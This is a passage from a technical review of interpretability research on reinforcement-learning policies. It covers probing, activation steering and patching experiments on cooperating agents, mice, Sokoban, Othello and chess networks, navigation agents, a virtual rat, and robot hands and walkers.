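An agent near its port must choose between waiting and poking, and Jiang and colleagues looked for units related to each choice. "Hold" units are most active when the agent is close to its port and its partner is far from the other port. Formally, their activity correlates significantly with the difference between the two distances. "Proceed" units are most active when both agents are close to their ports, so their activity correlates with each distance separately. Both kinds were more common in the cooperative phase than in the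 solo phase.

The researchers ranked the units of each kind by the strength of their correlation, zeroed the activity of the top 1 to 40, and let the agents play. The effects differed between the two kinds.

| Units removed | Total pokes | Successful trials | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Little change | Fewer | More |
| Proceed | 73% fewer | Fewer | No increase |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

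The random units came from those with no significant correlation. Removing the same number of them had little effect, and so did removing enough of them to match the variance of the hold or proceed units. The different results for hold and proceed units are stronger evidence than a general drop in performance would be.

Removing hold units had the effect expected from their supposed role. The agents kept poking at about the same overall rate but poked more often when the partner wasn't ready, as if they could no longer take its absence into account. Zero is a normal value for these units because the network sets any negative activity to zero, so silencing a hold unit puts it in the state it would have if there were no reason to wait.

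The role of the proceed units is less clear. An agent might rarely poke after their removal because it never registers its partner as ready and so waits indefinitely, or because it can no longer find its port. The agents' movements after the removal would help to distinguish these explanations. If they still walked to the port and stopped beside it, they had probably lost the signal that the partner was ready, but if they wandered, the removal had damaged navigation.

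The definitions themselves leave room for this problem because they rely on correlation. Suppose a unit encodes only the agent's own distance, and the two agents' distances vary equally and have a correlation of ρ. The strength of the unit's correlation with the difference between the distances is then

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0.71 if the distances are unrelated and 0.5 if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, its correlation with the partner's distance is also 0.5. With thousands of timesteps, correlations of this size would easily be significant, so a unit with no information about the partner could qualify as a hold unit, a proceed unit or both.

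Ranking the units reduces the problem for hold units, because units that encode the difference itself will rank first. It helps less with proceed units when the agents move together, because both distances then give nearly the same information. A stricter control would remove units that correlate with the agent's own distance but not with the partner's distance once the agent's own is held fixed. The random control drew only from units not significantly related to the task, so it could not show whether the effects depended on partner information in particular.

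Removing units also tests only the effect of losing their activity. The opposite test is to raise the activity of hold units while the partner is ready, which should make the agent wait. Steering along a probe's direction extends this test to a feature spread over many units.

### How far the comparison with mice goes

Jiang and colleagues found similar patterns in the mice's anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps guide social decisions. Some neurons varied with the partner's position, and mice with more of these neurons cooperated better. A classifier could predict from the neurons' activity shortly before a poke whether a mouse was about to wait for its partner or go ahead with the poke. Silencing the region reduced cooperation. Interrupting its activity for one second just before a joint poke also reduced cooperation, but doing so just after one had no effect on later trials.

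These experiments show that cooperation depends on the region, but they do not show that it depends on the neurons that track the partner, because the silencing was not limited to those neurons. Jiang and colleagues say that the causal role of specific representations in mice "remains to be tested". UCLA Health's press release, *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, nevertheless describes the removal of units from the agents as confirming that specialised circuits drive cooperation in both biological and artificial systems. In the pursuit study, too, the researchers removed shared dimensions only from the agents, because removing them from a living brain is technically very difficult.

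The similarity between mice and agents may come mostly from the task. Any system that succeeds at the poking game must act differently depending on how far away the partner is, so something inside it must vary with that distance. Even a short hand-written program with the rule "wait if the partner is more than two steps behind" would contain a quantity that meets the definition of a hold unit. Likewise, any two systems that respond to each other's positions are likely to have correlated activity. The matching statistics show that mice and agents solved similar problems, but they could have solved them in very different ways.

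It would be better evidence of a common mechanism if similar interventions caused similar failures in mice and agents. Silencing the mouse region with a drug reduced successful trials without changing the number of misses, whereas removing hold units from the agents increased misses. This difference doesn't rule out a common mechanism, because the drug would have suppressed both the neurons for waiting and those for going ahead. A fair test would be to silence only the mouse neurons that respond when the partner is far away and check whether the mice then poke too early.

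Both teams acknowledge differences between brains and networks. Zhang and colleagues note that they could record only a small fraction of each mouse's brain but every unit of the agents, and that the two cell types have no direct counterpart in the networks. They still conclude that shared dynamics are a general property of interacting neural systems. A more modest case for the comparison is that researchers can test precise interventions in artificial agents that they cannot yet perform in animals, and use the results to choose which hypotheses to test in animals.

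The mouse results also inspired a network design. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation that covers the same poking task, describes agents with two attention heads, each of which selects the parts of the input to use. Without instruction, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings. These agents did significantly better in unfamiliar social situations than agents with one head or with a standard image-processing network. Handling partner information separately may therefore be useful, whether or not mouse brains do it the same way.

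## Intervention studies: whether a policy uses what a probe can read

A policy may not use the direction that a linear probe finds, so researchers test whether it does by changing the hidden state. In the UCLA experiments, removing hold and proceed units changed how agents responded to a partner whose position they received as input. A partner's goal is harder to test because the agent has to infer it, and a small experiment that tried to change an inferred goal mostly failed. Similar interventions have worked far better on networks that play puzzles and board games, but these target representations of the board or the agent's own plan more than representations of another agent.

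### One goal stored in two places

Suppose the ego agent's hidden state in the kitchen game consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Both are around +1 when the partner is fetching onions and around −1 when the partner is about to serve. h₁ is more reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around those values, compared with 1 for h₂. The policy uses only h₂, so the ego agent fetches a dish if h₂ is positive and an onion if it is negative. h₁ might serve some other purpose, such as predicting future reward.

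The best linear probe weights each number by the inverse of its noise variance, so h₁ counts four times as much as h₂. Its direction, scaled to length one, is w = (0.97, 0.24). The probe identifies the partner's goal about 99% of the time, while the policy uses only h₂ and responds correctly 84% of the time.

Steering along the probe's direction changes h to h + αw. If the hidden state is (1, 1), setting α to −2.43 exactly reverses the probe's score and gives (−1.35, 0.41). The probe now indicates a partner about to serve, but h₂ is still positive, so the ego agent fetches a dish as before. A push strong enough to make h₂ negative would also move h₁ below −3, which is four standard deviations from its usual value for a serving partner. In a real network, such a large push could change behaviour simply by damaging the network's computation.

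Removing the direction has a similar problem. Subtracting the part of h that lies along w turns (1, 1) into (−0.18, 0.71). The policy now responds correctly 77% of the time, down from 84%. The policy depends only on the partner's goal, but this small drop makes that dependence look weak. A new probe fitted after the removal would also be right 77% of the time, so h still contains information about the goal.

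Steering works in this example if the direction is instead the difference between the average hidden states for the two goals, (2, 2). Subtracting it from (1, 1) gives (−1, −1), and the ego agent changes its errand. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports the same contrast in a language model that can call tools. A probe perfectly separated two types of heading in the model's text, but the model still made an average of 1.235 tool calls when steered along the probe's direction, compared with 0.235 for a mean difference of the same length and 1.680 for a random direction. A weakness of the mean difference is that it includes everything else that differs between the two conditions. If serving partners usually stand near the dishes, the direction will contain their position as well as their goal.

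*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which some directions change a language model's behaviour even though none of the decoders tested could read the relevant information from its activity.

### Patching and its controls

In patching, also called activation patching, the researcher runs the policy in two episodes and copies part of its activity from one into the same part of the network in the other, then lets the rest of the computation continue as normal. This doesn't require choosing a direction. In the two-number example, copying h₂ from an episode with a serving partner changes the ego agent's errand, while copying h₁ does not, which shows that the policy uses h₂ rather than h₁.

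The two episodes should differ only in the property under test, because the patch also carries over any other differences. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes in its review of the method that the results depend on the choice of runs, the size of the patched part and the measure of behaviour. For a recurrent policy, a sensible first step is to copy the entire hidden state. If that doesn't change the policy's behaviour, its memory of the partner doesn't affect what it does in that situation, and there is little point in searching the hidden state for a direction that represents the property.

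Patching one part at a time can also miss information that the network stores twice. Suppose an agent waits whenever either of two units is active, and both are active. Silencing either alone has no effect, but silencing both makes the agent go ahead. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined interactions between parts of three language models. Measured by mean square, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible in 171 of 185 runs when two parts were patched together as when they were patched separately.

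Steering experiments need more than one random direction for comparison. If the probe's direction were no different from a random one, it would have a one in 20 chance of producing a larger effect than all of 19 random directions. A probe fitted to shuffled labels or to an unrelated property gives a stricter comparison.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot models, defines steerability as how closely steering a property reproduces the effect of really changing it. In the kitchen, that would mean comparing the steered agent with the same agent, unsteered, when its partner really is about to serve.

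### A partner's corridor

Cao's blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* shows how hard these experiments are to interpret. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9×7 grid and have to reach goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent is given its own goal but not the other's, and they lose reward if they collide in a bottleneck. Their recurrent network has a hidden state of 32 numbers for each of the 63 tiles, or 2,016 in total.

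A linear probe for the partner's corridor had a macro F1 score of 0.344 at the start of an episode, which is about chance, and 0.903 by step five. The low starting score suggests that the agent's own goal contained little information about its partner's. But by step five the partner could be in or just outside its corridor, so a probe on the raw observation might do nearly as well. Cao does not report that comparison.

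Cao next scaled the probe's direction for a corridor to match the size of the hidden state and added it to that state during a live episode. The action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but the agent's longer-term behaviour did not change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor shifted the probabilities more than a random direction did, by a factor of 1.35. If the three corridor directions and the random one were interchangeable, at least one corridor direction would produce a larger shift than the random one 75% of the time, so this is hardly evidence of an effect.

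Cao suggests that the policy stores the partner's goal across many dimensions and uses a different direction from the probe's. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account of why steering fails. They derived it for a language model's choice of words, but the algebra also applies to a policy that chooses actions with a softmax. A small step v in the hidden state changes the total probability of a chosen set of actions by about

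σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv lists the changes in the actions' scores, and r is 1 for each action in the set and 0 for the others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each action by its current probability. The first factor measures how much the step affects the output, and the third measures whether the step favours the actions in the set.

The middle factor equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the set's current probability. It is 0.5 when p is 50% but about 0.1 when p is 1%. An agent that is already almost certain of its next move therefore barely responds to a small push, even along the direction the policy uses. Shafran and Geva found in four language models that a low first factor reduced the effect of steering by 84% and a low middle factor by 95%. When they restricted probes to directions that strongly affect the output, median steering performance improved by 17–118%,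 depending on the model, while concept-detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

Two other explanations are specific to the corridor game. If the injection lasted only one step, the network could have corrected it at the next, since the agent could still see its partner. The agent also has its own goal to reach, wherever the partner is going. Believing that the partner is heading right might make it wait at an entrance or take a slightly different path, but should rarely change its destination. A more sensitive test would check whether the agent yields at moments when the best action depends on the partner's corridor.

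The two agents also shared one set of weights, which Cao considers a massive confound. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes this arrangement as common in multi-agent training. The chance-level score at the start suggests that shared weights don't reveal the partner's private goal, but they do make the partner a copy of the ego agent. A feature that works for a copy might reflect the network's own habits and fail for other partners. Training the agents separately, then testing each with partners from other training runs, would address this. Cao labelled the post "Part 1", but no second part appears to have followed.

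### Plans in Sokoban

Cao's method came from Bush and colleagues, who used their probes' directions to steer a single agent in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent's network has three recurrent layers. Each layer updates three times per timestep and holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board. Each edit added a probe's direction to the numbers for a single square. These edits made the agent take the longer of two routes in at least 90% of cases, while edits with random directions did so in at most about a third. The 200 test levels for each kind of intervention came from rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

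The researchers repeated these edits instead of injecting them once. They marked the short route as "never" at every timestep and kept pushing towards the long route until the agent reached the relevant square. A few steps later, in their examples, the probes decoded a changed plan from the agent's hidden state. The informative squares are the ones the researchers hadn't edited, because a probe will naturally detect an edit at the square where they made it.

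Other evidence suggests that the agent builds these plans step by step. When the researchers made it stand still for five timesteps, which gave it 15 extra internal updates, the decoded plans better predicted what it later did. During training, the agent's ability to solve more levels with extra time increased as its plans became easier to decode.

These results concern the agent's own plan, since Sokoban has no other agent. They are relevant to partner modelling because they show that a probe's direction can control behaviour over an entire episode. The same method may have worked so much better here because a plan for a particular square is much closer to the agent's next actions than a belief about which corridor someone else will take.

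### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) examined a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far. The network never received a picture of the board, but nonlinear probes could recover the board from its activity. Editing that activity changed the network's predictions. Linear probes for black, white and empty tiles were much less accurate, at about 75%.

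*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced the failure to the choice of labels. The network stores a disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the other player. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 34–37% for probes on a network with random weights. The colour that counts as "mine" switches at every move, so no fixed direction can represent black. A linear probe can fail for the same reason on a kitchen policy that stores only which way to send its partner.

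Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity in each layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted an error for each illegal move predicted and each legal move left out. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 test positions.

| Edit | No intervention | Adding a linear direction | Earlier nonlinear method |
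|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Empty a tile | 2.73 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The baseline is no intervention rather than random directions, but a change in a random direction would be very unlikely to produce the correct set of legal moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports error counts near zero even when several edits are combined. Nanda and colleagues found that the edit worked only when they changed enough layers, possibly because later layers can still use information from earlier ones.

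The labels "mine" and "yours" here describe only the board and whose turn it is, not a distinction between self and other. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so there was no opponent with a goal or skill level to represent. The network also predicts both sides' moves and receives no reward for winning, so it isn't a control policy.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes on the first layer read the board about as well in a one-layer Othello network as in larger ones. Interventions showed that the one-layer network did not use this information to choose its next move, while a four-layer network did.

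### Future moves in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it stores 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a much smaller one doesn't. Each solution has at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

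For each chess puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, so that the correct first move no longer worked. They ran the network on both boards, then copied the activity at one square in one layer from the altered board into the run on the original. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%.

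The control was the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 other squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's destination. It averaged 0.55. The network therefore depends heavily on information stored at the square of a move that the player has yet to make.

The researchers also found one way this information reaches the first move. An attention head passes information between squares, with a weight for every pair. In one head, zeroing the weight from the third move's destination to the first move's destination reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on a randomly initialized one.

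Jenner and colleagues found no similar effect for the opponent's reply. In 83% of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, so patching that square can't separate the effects of the two moves. In the remaining puzzles, the reply's square was not especially important. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that suppressing the opponent's best response doesn't make the first move look worse.

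If the second explanation is right, the experiment could not have detected the network's use of the reply. Removing a strong reply from the network's calculation should make the move before it look better, but the researchers measured how much worse that move looked. A better test would use positions with a tempting move that fails only because of one particular reply. If the network relies on its representation of that reply, patching the representation should make the network play the tempting move.

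Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer puzzles. Patching showed effects for the fifth and, more weakly, the seventh move in the sequence, both made by the player, but no significant direct role for the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, when these landed on separate squares. Probes still predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although probes on a random network also did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones. The network may use the opponent's replies indirectly, or store them in places that patching a single square misses.

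Cruz also studied puzzles with two good first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the third move of one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the other first move. This is good evidence that the network uses information about alternative plans. The network receives only a position, so it can estimate what a strong player would do but has no information about a particular opponent's habits or skill. Even a clear effect for the opponent's reply would therefore not show that the network represents that individual opponent.

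A representation can affect a network's output without determining it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles that Leela's network solved in an intermediate layer but got wrong in its final output. Patching showed that representations of future moves still influenced the output in these puzzles, but the later layers tended to favour safer moves. Steering the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats restored the correct solution in 71.7% of the puzzles.

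On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, this steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 50 random directions as the control. "Threats" here is a score that an older chess program computes from the position, so the result doesn't concern an opponent's intentions. Sandmann and colleagues chose the direction by calculating which change in activity would most affect the network's preference for reducing threats. Steering is more likely to succeed with such a direction than with a probe's, but its success is weaker evidence that the network has a separate feature for threats.

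### Why a grid-shaped hidden state helps

The Sokoban and Leela networks keep a separate group of numbers for each square, so researchers can guess where to find information about that square and can use the same probe for every square. For Sokoban, a probe that reads a square's 32 numbers and chooses among five answers needs 160 weights. A probe that read all 2,048 numbers in the layer would need 10,240 weights for each square, which would make it much easier to fit accidental patterns.

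Interventions benefit even more from a layout of squares, because a researcher can block one path, leave another alone, and predict exactly where the agent should go. The other squares also serve as controls, as they did in the chess experiments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the same layout to interpret features by the squares where they are most active.

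A network can move information between squares, so researchers still need to check that each position in the hidden state corresponds to the same square on the board. Bush and colleagues found that probes reading a 3×3 patch of the hidden state did hardly any better than probes reading one square, so their network mostly stores the plan for a square at that square.

Cao applied the method to pretrained *Overcooked* policies, which had no such layout. They compressed the 5×5 kitchen into 64 numbers with no fixed link to its tiles. Adding a probe's direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, the value of one soup. But the edit could not specify which dish or who was holding it, so the drop could have come from either a mistaken belief about the kitchen or general disruption.

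A grid could help researchers study how an agent represents its partner's route, though not its partner's skill, which has no location on the board. Researchers could train two agents separately on puzzles that require both of them, then edit one agent's hidden state at the squares where it encodes the other's future path. If the agent uses that prediction, it should give way at exactly those squares. Researchers may have to build suitable puzzles first, because Cao found no existing two-player Sokoban levels. When two agents trained on ordinary levels, one solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner to avoid the penalty for moving.

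## Decoding studies of a policy's own body and position

Sensors measure most of what a policy needs to know about its own body, including a robot arm's joint angles, so decoding these facts from the hidden state usually shows little. Decoding is more informative for properties that no sensor measures, such as a jammed joint, an unusual load, or a location that the agent has to work out from its own movements. There is good evidence that policies with memory infer hidden physical properties, but researchers have mostly probed properties of the surroundings or of an object in the robot's hand. The evidence about the body itself comes mainly from behaviour.

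### Body state, body model and self-model

Research on humans offers some useful distinctions. Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, describe the body schema as a representation of the body's structure and position that guides movement. They also describe a minimal self, which includes a sense of agency (being the one who causes an action) and a sense of ownership (being the one who undergoes an experience). For a network, the testable part of this is whether its activity marks one body as the one that its commands move. The body's structure and position also change at very different rates, so it helps to keep three things apart:

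| | What it covers | Example in a robot | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body state | Current posture, motion and location | The tilt of the torso | A readout of a momentary property that the current input lacks |
| Body model | Lasting properties of the body | Which knee has jammed | A readout that stays the same across movements and changes when the body does |
| Self-model | Which body is the agent's own | Which of two visible arms obeys its commands | A feature that switches when the two arms swap roles |

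A body that never changes is hard to study with probes. If a policy always trains with the same legs, its weights can encode their length, so its hidden state doesn't have to. Even if the hidden state did encode the length, researchers couldn't fit a probe for it without examples of different lengths. They therefore have to vary the body, preferably during training too, just as they had to vary the partners in the kitchen experiments.

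Even when a study varies the robot's body, long-legged robots move differently from short-legged ones, so any classifier may be able to infer leg length from a second or two of joint angles. The two usual baselines, a probe on recent observations and actions and a probe on an untrained network, are therefore especially important. Researchers can also compare moments when different bodies have the same posture and speed, to distinguish a model of the body from a representation of its current state.

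### Navigating without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses. These agents later inspired the blind cooks in the kitchen experiments. Each agent had to reach a given point in a house it had never visited, and could move forward 0.25 m, turn 10° left or right, or stop. It had a recurrent network and earned reward mainly for getting closer to the goal. The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, while agents without memory almost always failed. They averaged 62.9% on a path-efficiency score, where the shortest possible path scores 100% and a failure scores zero.

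A noiseless sensor gives the agent its location and heading relative to the start at every step, so decoding its current position would show nothing. But the agent has no collision sensor, so it has to detect collisions by comparing how far it moved with how far a forward step should have taken it. A linear classifier trained on the hidden state identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, and one using only ten of the 3,072 units reached 96%.

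Wijmans and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% expected from guessing, a weak baseline. But the distance moved depends on the squares of the changes in the agent's coordinates, so a linear probe on the last two positions would struggle with the same task. The network has therefore probably done some of the computation itself. This is the study's clearest case of an inferred body state, though it concerns only the immediate past.

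Most of the other results concern the house. The researchers trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering only places within 2.5 m of its path. Each plan's score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area. The average was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with the memory of an untrained agent that had followed the same path. The untrained agent is a necessary baseline because the network that draws the plans can learn what houses usually look like.

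They also gave the first agent's final memory to a second blind agent, which then made the same journey. Its paths scored 85.0%, 22 points higher than the first agent's and 13 points higher than those of second agents that started with an empty memory. The 13-point difference is the better measure of the memory's contribution, because second agents outscored the first agents even without it. The second agent had trained with memories of this kind, so it worked as an elaborate decoder. Its success shows that the memory contains usable information about the house, but not that the first agent uses that information in the same way.

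Restricting the first agent's memory tests more directly whether the agent uses it. The agent's performance improved as it could draw on more past steps, up to about 1,000, in which it typically travelled 89 m. A decoder given the memory could estimate the agent's position 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m when given the memory from a different episode. The decoder was less accurate on detours that led nowhere, so the memory is also selective. This fits the theoretical argument that a policy need not keep information that will never affect its actions.

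Agents that can see may have much less need to remember a floor plan. For agents with a depth camera, the trained memory scored slightly lower than the untrained one on overlap (40.1% against 42.9%) but higher on a measure that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8% against 53.1%).

In a further experiment, the researchers gave a second agent the first agent's memory and switched off the second agent's location sensor, so it had to infer its location from its own actions. It often completed journeys of up to 5 m. An agent returning to the start can make progress simply by turning round and walking straight, so a probe for location would be informative. Because all the agents have the same cylindrical body, the experiments cannot test whether they would form a lasting model of it.

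### Posture and movement in a virtual rat

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, used methods from neuroscience to find out which aspects of movement each part of a policy encodes. Their simulated rat has 38 controllable degrees of freedom. One network controls it in four tasks: jumping over gaps, foraging in a maze, climbing out of a bowl-shaped valley, and tapping a ball twice with 800 milliseconds between taps. The network has a recurrent core, which learns to predict reward and feeds one to three more recurrent layers that produce the movements.

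The researchers sorted moments of behaviour into 50 clusters, for example by posture, and averaged the network's activity within each. They then made two 50 × 50 tables. K gives the similarity between each pair of clusters in the network's activity, and L gives their similarity in the behaviour itself. After centring both tables, the match between them is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of clusters. The result, known as centred kernel alignment, is one if the tables are proportional and zero if they are unrelated.

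The movement layers matched fast movements (5–25 Hz) better than the core did. The core's match was weaker overall and strongest for slow movements (0.3–5 Hz). Even the layer closest to the output did not strongly encode the forces at the joints. The movement layers also encoded shared behaviours, such as running, in similar ways across tasks, while the core's activity differed more.

Interventions supported this division of labour. Holding 64 units in the final layer at their average activity disrupted a spinning jump. Doing the same to core units left the jump intact, but the rat sometimes missed its target. Replaying the activity recorded during a spin sometimes made the rat spin, and this worked more reliably in layers nearer the output.

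These results concern how a network organises a body state that it receives as input. The inputs include joint angles, paw contacts and body velocity, which reach the movement layers both directly and through the core. The rat's body also stays the same throughout, so there was no reason for the network's activity to encode a model of it. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, a 2026 study of a simulated runner, also deals with quantities that the policy senses. Simpler models fitted to the runner's policy indicated that torso height and thigh angles strongly influence its joint commands.

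A later project trained a network to control a virtual rat's body using recorded movements of real rats. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the network's activity accurately predicted activity in the real rats' brains. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) corrected *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* to fix an error that had excluded some neurons. The corrected data cover 2,654 neurons in the striatum and 1,177 in the motor cortex, and the conclusions did not change. A good match with brain activity doesn't by itself show that the network stores information about the body that its inputs lack.

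McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, show why structure in plots of hidden states should be interpreted with caution. They trained policies to pick up an object with a robot gripper, then reduced the 64 numbers in a hidden layer to three dimensions for plotting. In trained policies, hidden states with similar rewards lay close together. But an untrained policy showed nearly the same pattern when its input was a camera image compressed by a separate, previously trained network.

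The pattern could also come from the passage of time. The plots show three successful episodes. In each, the reward rises as the gripper approaches the object, and neighbouring timesteps look alike. An orderly path through the hidden states could therefore reflect little more than the gripper's changing position in the image.

### What a robot hand remembers

OpenAI's experiments with a robot hand bear more directly on inferred physical properties, because object size, friction, joint damping, motor strength and other properties changed from one training episode to the next. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a recurrent policy in simulation to turn a block to a given orientation, then ran it on a real hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The policy received the fingertip positions and the block's position and orientation relative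 to the target, but not the joint angles.

When the physics stayed fixed, simulated policies with and without memory performed equally well, but memory helped when the physics varied. On the real hand, the median number of consecutive successful rotations was 13 with memory and 3.5 without. Each median comes from only ten trials, which the researchers ran at different times on a hand that often needed repair. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell from the policy's recurrent state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

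*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) probed a similar policy with a small network of 64 hidden units, which predicted whether a property was above or below its average. Accuracy was near chance at the start of an episode. It soon rose above 80% for the cube's size but stayed at 50–60% for its mass. The policy that only turned a block stored more information about mass, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to toss the block.

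The same probe also worked better on block-turning policies trained with more varied physics, with accuracy for cube size rising from 68% to 83% across four policies. This fits the idea that varied training makes it useful for a policy to infer properties such as cube size, but the policies trained with more variety had also trained for longer.

The researchers then asked how precisely the policy stored the cube's size. They divided the range of sizes into eight equal parts, so a predictor with no information would have an uncertainty of 3 bits. The trained predictor's uncertainty fell to about 2 bits and levelled off, which is roughly equivalent to narrowing the eight parts down to four. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that policies store only the information they need to act optimally, but the sensors may not have allowed greater precision. The predictor was also trained only on hidden states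 from 4.8 seconds into an episode, so it may have missed information that the network stored differently later.

Two of the four probed properties describe the cube, and the others are gravity and the length of a timestep, so none belongs to the hand. A probe on recent fingertip and cube positions would be a fairer baseline than chance, since those positions may reveal the cube's size quite directly.

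The researchers' evidence about the hand itself comes from simulated runs of up to 50 cube flips in which they disabled a random joint partway through. The failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adapted, but stayed slightly above the rate in runs where the joint was disabled from the start. In separate runs, they erased the policy's recurrent state, which made the next flips slower but caused almost no extra failures.

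Jamming a joint, letting the policy adapt and then erasing its memory would test whether the memory holds the adaptation. If it does, failures should rise again after the erasure. Researchers could also train a probe to identify the jammed joint. The probe would need to work when the hand is in the same posture with and without the fault, because otherwise it could simply detect from the fingertip positions that the joint never moves.

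### Walking on an unfamiliar body

More recent walking policies have to infer much more about their bodies. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that walks and withstands pushes using only measurements from its joints, without the inertial sensor that walking robots normally use to measure tilt and rotation. The policy therefore has to infer the robot's orientation. The researchers also trained a separate network to estimate the missing readings from the same joint measurements. An accurate estimator would show that the inputs contain this information, but only a probe on the policy could show where the policy's own activations encode it.

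In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed a walking policy layer by layer. Their robot cannot sense the terrain ahead and relies on a recurrent memory of its joint readings, rotation and past actions. Linear probes could read selected properties of the robot's state and the terrain up to the last layer before the output. However, training also required the memory to hold enough information to reconstruct these properties, so the result doesn't show what reward alone would produce. This requirement didn't apply directly to the later layers, which may keep the information because the policy needs it there or may simply pass it along.

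The best recent evidence of adaptation to a changed body comes from Liu, Pathak and Agarwal's *LocoFormer* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train a single policy on randomly generated two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots, without giving it a description of its current body. The policy is a transformer that can use up to 18 seconds of past observations, and it keeps its memory when it starts a new attempt after a fall.

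Liu and colleagues tested it in simulation on ten robot designs that it had not encountered in training. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from zero to one:

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds to adapt | 0.98 |
| Description of the body, short memory | 0.78 |
| Ordinary recurrent network, no description | 0.37 |
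| Specialist trained on each robot | 0.99 |

A policy with a long memory did better than one with a short memory and an explicit description of its body. On real robots, the long-memory policy walked on three legs when the researchers locked a knee, which had not happened in training. It switched from rolling to walking when they locked its wheels, and it adapted to added weight and to stilts.

The researchers also tracked the average activity in the network's second layer on four humanoid designs. The activity looked similar across designs in the first second but formed separate clusters by five seconds. They interpret the clusters as stable internal models of each body. But different bodies soon develop different gaits, so their sensor readings diverge, and even a network without memory could produce separate clusters. If the network had a body model, the clusters would stay separate even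 when two robots had the same recent sensor readings but different earlier histories.

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a system that predicts the movements of several four-legged robots, and its recurrent state also separates by robot. The network receives a description of the body at every step, so it doesn't need to infer the body, and such clusters alone can't show that a network has done so.

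### A model of the body or a motor correction

A simpler explanation for all this adaptation could be that the network stores only a correction to its motor commands and no model of the body. Nothing in the network would then distinguish a load from any other cause of sluggish movement, just as nothing does in the industrial controller whose accumulated error can be used to infer a box's weight.

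The two explanations predict different behaviour when one fault calls for different corrections in different postures. Take a light arm of length L that holds a mass m at an angle θ from the vertical, while a taut cable adds a constant resistance b. The motor must supply a torque of

τ = mgL sin θ + b

where g is the strength of gravity. With an arm half a metre long held level, a 1 kg load requires about 4.9 newton-metres, and so does a cable with that resistance and no load. If the arm then moves to 30° from the vertical, the load needs only 2.45 newton-metres, but the cable still needs 4.9. A policy that stores a single correction will start with the same torque in both cases. A policy that stores the cause can start with the right one.

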